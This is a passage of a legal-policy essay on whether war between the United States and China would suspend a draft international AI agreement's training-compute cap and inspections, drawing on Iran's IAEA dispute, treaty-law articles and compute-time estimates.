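Iran is closer to the AI case, because inspectors there were checking a possible weapons programme. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* recounts. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on practical steps for resuming inspections. They also agreed that their existing rights and obligations were "not modified or amended", according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*.

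The inspectors did not return to the bombed sites. On 20 November the agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, that Iran "must comply fully and without qualification". China and Russia voted against it. The Iran war of 2026 began three months later.

The agency's legal position has been that the fighting does not change Iran's duty to accept inspections. In a confidential report in June 2026, the agency said that Iran's safeguards agreement, the treaty under which it accepts inspections, "cannot be suspended by Iran under any circumstances", according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). In October Grossi told the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

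Iran has mainly argued that circumstances prevent normal inspections. In September it called them "materially impracticable" during continuing attacks, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, which is Iranian state media. In November it told the agency that talks could not proceed under American threats. It also reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume its obligations in full once "legal and actual conditions" allowed, the Associated Press reported. In neither statement did Iran claim that war ended the agreement.

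Iran's opponents accepted part of this argument. In a September statement to the board, Britain, France, Germany and the United States recognised that safety concerns had affected the agency's work, but said that no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors out (reproduced in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by 19 November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

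A judge in the AI case could use the same distinction. The United States might still owe China access to American data centres, but have an excuse for refusing it while missiles were landing nearby. The excuse would end when the danger did, and the treaty would not need to be revived. Iran's case is a limited precedent, because no court has ruled on Iran's position and the International Law Commission's articles do not cover agreements between a country and an international organisation, such as Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran also owes the IAEA access, whereas much of the access under the draft AI agreement goes directly to a rival government.

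A gap in inspections would matter more for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA can no longer account for 440.9 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which it would normally verify every month. If inspectors find that uranium, they can still weigh it. But a trained model is a file that a government can copy and hide, and the chips that trained it look the same afterwards. During an 18-month gap like Iran's, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform about 4.7 × 10^26 operations, roughly 470 times the training cap.

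If war broke out during the AI agreement's first 120 days, before countries had finished registering their chips, inspectors might have no reliable starting count to return to. The IAEA faces a similar problem in Iran. Its inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the 2025 strikes began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

### Separating the cap from the inspections

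If the inspections stopped lawfully, the United States might argue that the training cap had to stop too. Separability is the question of whether one provision of a treaty can stop applying while the rest remains in force.

Cardozo applied his compatibility test to one provision at a time. A provision could fail on its own or "by force of connection with an inseparable scheme". The suspension of other parts of the treaty does not decide whether a provision survives, and the whole treaty falls only if it is indivisible. *Clark* went further and split a single clause.

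Article 11 of the International Law Commission's articles begins from the opposite position. Suspension affects the whole treaty, unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise, or the clauses to be suspended meet all of these conditions:

1. They are separable from the rest of the treaty in their application.
2. Accepting them was not an essential basis of the other party's consent to the treaty as a whole.
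3. Continued performance of the rest would not be unjust.

The Commission took these conditions from Article 44 of the Vienna Convention. They matter here because the case for stopping inspections is much stronger than the case for lifting the cap. Under Cardozo's approach, a government that wanted to escape the cap would have to show that it was inseparable from the inspections, whereas Article 11 would require the cap's defender to show that the two were separable.

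The cap on runs above 10^24 FLOP probably meets the first condition, since a company can obey it without an inspector present. The permission system for runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP does not, because it needs inspectors to grant approval. A judge would have to choose between banning those runs during the war and leaving them uncontrolled.

#### Whether verification was an essential basis of consent

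The second condition is the most difficult for a defender of the cap, because a government could say that it would never have accepted limits it could not check. The drafters' commentary supports that argument. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also say that current verification methods need physical access. Without inspection, each government would have to rely on its enemy's promise.

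Article 11 protects the consent of "the other Party", so this argument is weaker for the country that ends the clauses. If the United States expelled China's inspectors while China was still willing to admit American ones, the United States could not easily rely on its own loss of assurance, but China could say that its consent had depended on access. If both countries expelled inspectors on the same day, each could make that argument against the other.

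The main reply is that national intelligence could replace part of what the inspectors did. The draft already relies heavily on it. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort using satellites, intercepted communications and other sources, and both efforts would continue in wartime whatever happened to the treaty.

Earlier arms agreements give this reply some support. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile launchers in 1972 without inspecting each other's territory, relying on satellites and similar means. The 1963 test ban worked without inspectors, but the parties left out underground tests because those were hard to detect. Rivals have accepted limits without inspection when they could detect a breach from outside. The United States and Russia also continued to recognise New START's numerical limits without inspections after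 Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

A large training run is harder to see than a missile launcher, because satellite images reveal little about what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues accept that national intelligence alone would not detect every dangerous violation, and war would make detection harder. The draft forbids a country to hide its data centres from surveillance, but a judge would be unlikely to hold a country at war to that duty, because a satellite that can watch data centres can also watch troops.

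The argument from consent is also weaker for the general ban on superintelligence than for the numerical cap. A government that believed the preamble's warning would have a reason to observe the ban even if it could not inspect its rival, because breaking the ban too would not protect it from the rival's breach. The cap also restricts models that are useful and probably safe, so a government would lose more by observing it alone.

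#### Whether the remaining cap would be unjust

The United States proposed the third condition during the Vienna Convention negotiations. Its delegate feared that a country might drop some parts of a treaty and leave the other parties with an unfair remainder. The International Law Commission reads the condition as covering a significant imbalance to the other party's detriment.

Losing inspections on both sides need not cause such an imbalance, but it could if one country were much easier to watch than the other. Suppose American companies published the size and location of their data centres while China kept its own secret. China could check American compliance with the cap fairly well without inspectors, but the United States could not do the same for China. The American government might call continued performance unjust, but to prove it, the government would have to tell a judge what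 its intelligence agencies could and could not see.

An American judge following Cardozo could reasonably keep the cap and drop the inspections. The inspections exist only to support the cap, and even without them the cap would restrain every country that chose to obey it. An international tribunal applying Article 11 would find it harder to separate the two, and might release the parties from the cap unless it had evidence that intelligence gathering could detect large violations.

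Negotiators could settle whether the limits stand without inspection by adding an express wartime clause, since Article 11 applies only if the treaty does not provide otherwise. The clause could also require each data centre to keep sealed records of its power use until inspectors return. If a government refused to sign such a clause, a later judge would have good evidence that inspection had been essential to its consent.

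## Who would be released, for how long, and what could be undone

If the agreement has no wartime clause and a court finds that war has suspended the training cap, the court still has to decide which promises the suspension covers and when it ends. It may also have to decide what happens to any models a country trains during the suspension, since they will still exist when peace returns. No court has faced these questions for a limit on AI. The best guidance comes from treaty practice after the Second World War and from the International Law Commission's non-binding articles.

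### Parties outside the war

The Commission quotes two government letters from January 1948 on how the war had affected neutral parties. Ernest Gross, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote that the fighting had ended or suspended the execution of non-political multilateral treaties only "as between opposing belligerents". In the American view, these treaties had stayed in force between allies, between belligerents and neutrals, and among neutrals. The British Foreign Office similarly wrote that war had in principle "simply suspended" technical and non-political treaties between the enemies, and that they "revived automatically with the peace".

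This approach suits a postal convention, one of the British examples. A country at war can stop exchanging mail with its enemy but continue exchanging it with Switzerland. Some of the draft agreement's provisions could also be suspended toward one country and kept toward others. The United States could turn away Chinese inspectors but admit Japanese ones, or stop selling chips to China but continue selling them to Brazil.

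The training cap cannot be divided this way, because an American run above 10^24 FLOP would break the United States' promise to every party at once. If war suspended only the promise to China, China could not complain about the run, but Japan and Brazil still could. The run would remain unlawful unless every other party had also released the United States.

The Foreign Office's reasoning also fits the cap badly. It said such treaties are suspended between enemies because the break in peaceful relations makes them impossible to carry out. That is a good reason to suspend visits by Chinese inspectors, but the cap requires no contact with China.

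A government seeking release could reply that both letters concern non-political treaties, and that a limit on AI between rival powers is political. It could add that the Commission found government practice "not entirely consistent". It might also argue that a cap is useful only if all the leading AI powers observe it, so a judge must release the United States from the whole promise or from none of it. A defender of the cap could accept that choice and say that the promises to neutral countries are a reason to keep the cap.

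#### What neutral countries could do

If a judge followed the 1948 letters, neutral parties would have to stay below the cap even if the two strongest AI powers were ignoring it. The naval treaties between the world wars avoided this by letting the other parties suspend their obligations too. The draft agreement has no such clause. The Commission recognised that a party outside a war may have no ground for suspending a treaty and may only be able to seek an amendment. Under the draft, both the United States and China would have to agree to that amendment.

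Those two countries could also use the amendment process against the neutrals. If both wanted larger models for the war, they could agree in the Executive Council to raise the cap, and no other party could veto the change. The 1948 letters would then give the neutrals little protection, because the agreement itself would permit the larger training runs.

If only one belligerent wanted release, neutral parties would have more influence. They could object to its claim and impose sanctions. They might even invoke Article XII, which allows force against unauthorised work on superintelligence, because the belligerent would still owe them compliance with the cap. But a neutral country that bombed an American data centre would probably then be at war with the United States.

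None of this would help if the agreement were still bilateral. The Foreign Office thought that if all the parties to a non-political treaty were at war, the treaty would probably be suspended and then revive, but it noted that this had not yet happened. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a Foreign Office lawyer whom Ian Brownlie quotes in a United Nations report, would have treated such a treaty much like a bilateral one. He thought law-making treaties and permanent settlements would survive even if the war partly suspended their operation.

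### Conditions for suspending the limits

Under the Commission's Article 9, a government that wants to suspend a treaty because of war must notify the other parties, directly or through the depositary, which keeps the treaty's official records. The notice takes effect when the other parties receive it, unless it gives a later date. They may object within a reasonable time. If one does, the parties concerned must seek a peaceful settlement, and the issue stays open until they reach one.

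This procedure is slow compared with a training run. A large data centre could finish a prohibited run in a few days, before other governments had agreed on a reply. A government might also prefer not to give notice, since giving it would reveal to its enemy that it planned to train a larger model.

It is unclear whether secrecy would make the suspension invalid. The tribunal in *Güriş v. Syria* treated the lack of notice as decisive. Zrilič thinks this was a mistake, partly because the European Court of Justice in *Racke* accepted a suspension without the prior notice and waiting period that the Vienna Convention requires. He reads Article 9 as strongly encouraging governments to give notice unless they cannot reasonably do so during a war. The United States could easily notify China through a neutral embassy, so wanting secrecy would be a poor excuse for not giving notice.

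Under Article 12, a government also loses the right to suspend if, knowing the facts, it agrees that the treaty continues or behaves as though it has accepted this. Suppose that two months into the war, the President assures Japan and Brazil that the United States is still observing the cap, hoping they will do the same. A year later, the armed forces ask for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Japan could argue that the United States gave up its right to suspend through the President's assurance.

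The government could reasonably answer that its military need for a larger model was not clear when the war began. The Commission says that the relevant facts include the war's practical consequences for the treaty, which may not be clear at the outset, and this need might be one of those consequences. The longer the government had known about the need while promising to keep the cap, the weaker this answer would be.

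#### Self-defence and aggression

Article 14 allows a country defending itself under the United Nations Charter to suspend a treaty to the extent that it is incompatible with that defence. This would probably be a belligerent's best argument against neutral parties. The rule mainly concerns treaties between the attacker and its victim, but the Commission did not exclude the victim's treaties with other countries. A country under attack could therefore tell Japan and Brazil that it had to exceed the cap to defend itself.

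The right permits only suspension, not termination, and only as far as self-defence requires, so an American company could not rely on it to train a model for writing advertisements. It also does not override provisions that the parties designed to apply in war, so a judge who read the cap as such a provision could still enforce it against the victim of an attack.

Article 15 prevents an aggressor from suspending a treaty because of the war it started if the suspension would benefit it. Permission to train a larger model would clearly be a benefit. The two articles could therefore leave the cap binding only the attacker. Zrilič similarly thinks the war in Ukraine would give Ukraine more freedom than Russia to suspend or end treaties.

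In a war between the United States and China, each government would probably call the other the aggressor. The Commission relies mainly on the UN Security Council to identify the aggressor, and both countries have a veto there. Without a decision from the Council, a country accused of aggression could still invoke the ordinary rules on suspension. An American judge would probably leave the question of who started the war to the political branches.

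#### Breach, impossibility and changed circumstances

Article 18 preserves other grounds for suspending or ending a treaty, including a material breach by another party. Under the Vienna Convention, a country specially affected by a breach may usually suspend a multilateral treaty only in its relations with the country responsible. But if the breach radically changes every party's position, any innocent party may suspend its own performance towards everyone. The standard example is a breach of a disarmament treaty.

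That wider rule would suit a compute cap well. If China broke the agreement with a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the United States could claim release from its promises to Japan and Brazil as well as to China, and Japan could claim release too. But the United States would need evidence that China had broken the cap, whereas to claim release because of war, it would need to show only that there was a war and that the provision could not operate during it.

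Impossibility would rarely help a state seeking release. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can invoke it only if something indispensable to carrying out the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, and a temporary impossibility only allows suspension. Bombing might make it impossible to inspect a particular data centre, but a state could still refrain from a training run. A fundamental change of circumstances would be hard to prove for the cap, because some fighting between the parties is already foreseen in the draft.

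### When the limits would apply again

Whether war suspends or ends a treaty determines who has to act afterward. In the 1823 land case, Justice Washington expected suspended treaties to revive with peace, while *Karnuth* left the two governments to negotiate a new right of passage. Similarly, under the Commission's Article 13, countries need a new agreement to revive a treaty that war has ended. If war has only suspended it, one party may call for it to resume, and the result depends on the factors that justified the suspension, which normally stop applying when the conflict is over.

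The Commission leaves the exact date when a suspended treaty resumes to be settled case by case, which could cause a serious dispute about the AI limits. A ceasefire might last for years without a peace treaty, as it has in Korea since 1953. If a judge waited for a formal peace, both countries could keep training above the cap long after the fighting stopped. But restoring the cap on the first day of a ceasefire could bind a country that expected another attack within a week.

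The peace treaties of 1947 avoided this uncertainty for bilateral treaties by using notices. The treaty with Italy, for example, gave each Allied country six months to tell Italy which of their pre-war bilateral treaties it wanted to keep or revive. Treaties not named in a notice lapsed, so a similar clause would let the winners of a war decide whether a bilateral training cap returned.

#### Acts that obstruct resumption

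Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, suspending a treaty releases the parties from performing it only "in their mutual relations", which agrees with the 1948 letters. While the treaty is suspended, they must also refrain from "acts tending to obstruct the resumption of the operation of the treaty".

A judge might hesitate to apply this rule to a suspension caused by war. The rule covers suspensions under the treaty's own terms or under the Convention, and the Convention leaves the effects of hostilities to other law. The Commission's 2011 articles contain no equivalent duty, and the United States has never ratified the Convention. The rule would apply more naturally if a government had relied on a breach or a change of circumstances to suspend the treaty. Otherwise, a defender of the limits would have to argue that good faith imposes the same duty.

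If the duty did apply, it would probably prohibit a belligerent from destroying its chip records or removing monitoring equipment just to prevent later checks. It is less clear whether the duty would prohibit a large training run. The defender could argue that a run of 10^26 FLOP obstructs resumption because nobody can restore the situation that existed before it. The government would answer that the suspension exists to permit such runs, so prohibiting them would leave nothing suspended.

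A judge could take a position between the two, allowing the country to train the model but not to publish its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it. Once the weights were on the internet, no government could recover every copy. If the country kept them secret, it might still be possible to control the model after the war.

### How much training fits into a suspension

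Even a short suspension could be long enough for a prohibited run. The time a run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number that all the chips complete each second. Assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Scher and colleagues give the chip's maximum speed as 9.9 × 10^14 in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training, so this assumes that training uses about 40 per cent of its capacity. For 1,000 chips, the calculation is:

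10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | About 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | About 3 days | About 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | About 7 hours | 29 days |

These estimates are cautious. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 chips would reach the cap in two years, assuming 50 per cent use of each chip and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips would take about 12 days.

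At the slower speed, about 2,100 chips could reach the cap during a two-week naval clash. During a month's suspension, a data centre with 100,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap. A judge who suspended the cap for a short conflict therefore could not assume that little would happen before the cap resumed.

The draft deals with a training run that is still under way when the limits return. Article IV requires a party that discovers a run above the cap to report and halt it, and the run may continue only with the technical body's approval. The draft does not require the party to delete the partly trained model.

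#### A model that outlasts the war

Countries can make up for some suspended obligations later. Spain owed the United States $28,500 a year under a convention from the 1830s, and missed the payment for 1898, when the two countries were at war. In December 1899 it paid for 1898 and 1899, explaining that the debt had been suspended by the war and was binding again. A country that trained a model above the cap during a war could not make up for it in this way.

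The cap's return would not by itself affect a model trained during the war. Article IV prohibits training runs, and the general ban covers the deployment of a model only if it is a superintelligence. The draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, but only if Article IV was violated. If the suspension was lawful, the wartime run breached no obligation, at least none owed to the enemy. The owner could keep using the model and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

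The old cap could then preserve a wartime lead. Suppose the United States trained a model with 10^26 FLOP during the war, while China stopped at 10^25. If the cap of 10^24 returned on the day of the peace, China could not lawfully catch up, so it would have a strong reason to reject the old terms and finish a larger model first. Although the limits would legally only be suspended, the parties might have to negotiate a new agreement, as they would after a termination.

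A peace that restored only the original inspections might also leave the most dangerous wartime models largely unsupervised. According to Scher and colleagues, it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. If a model could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, they would want more invasive controls on its use in addition to controls on training.

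A defender of the cap could use these points before any suspension began. If a government asks for a suspension that will have permanent effects, a judge could require the kind of evidence needed to end the promise for good. The government could reply that the parties can limit the damage in one of three ways when they make peace.

Deletion would require each country to erase every model it had trained above the cap. This would come closest to restoring the pre-war position but would be very hard to verify. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single portable drive. Inspectors could watch an operator erase one copy without knowing whether another existed. Researchers would also remember what they had learned while building the model.

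**Sealing of weights.** The countries could encrypt the weights and divide the key between them, so neither could use the model alone. Governments might accept this more readily than deletion because they would not lose the model for good. But sealing would not reveal a hidden copy either. Another war might also suspend the duty to leave the seal intact, as it might for sealed chips.

Under a duty not to deploy, a country could keep the model but would promise not to run it. Inspectors would have a fair chance of detecting large-scale use, since serving millions of people takes many chips in monitored data centres. Small-scale use would be much harder to detect. Sixteen H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, and the draft does not require anyone to register a cluster of that size. The owner could also train smaller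 models on the model's answers. The technical body could refuse to approve that method for runs above 10^22 FLOP, but smaller runs need no approval.

A court would struggle to impose any of these duties without a term in the agreement or the peace treaty. The best argument for imposing one anyway would be that Article 14 permits suspension only as far as self-defence requires. A judge could hold that this allowed using the model to stop an attack, but not selling access to it after the war. That ruling would restrict the model's use without requiring its destruction.

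If neither country would give up its wartime models, they could raise the cap to the level of the largest model and let the other country catch up. This would make them equal again and might persuade both to accept new inspections. It would also raise the cap from 10^24 FLOP before the war to 10^26 after it.
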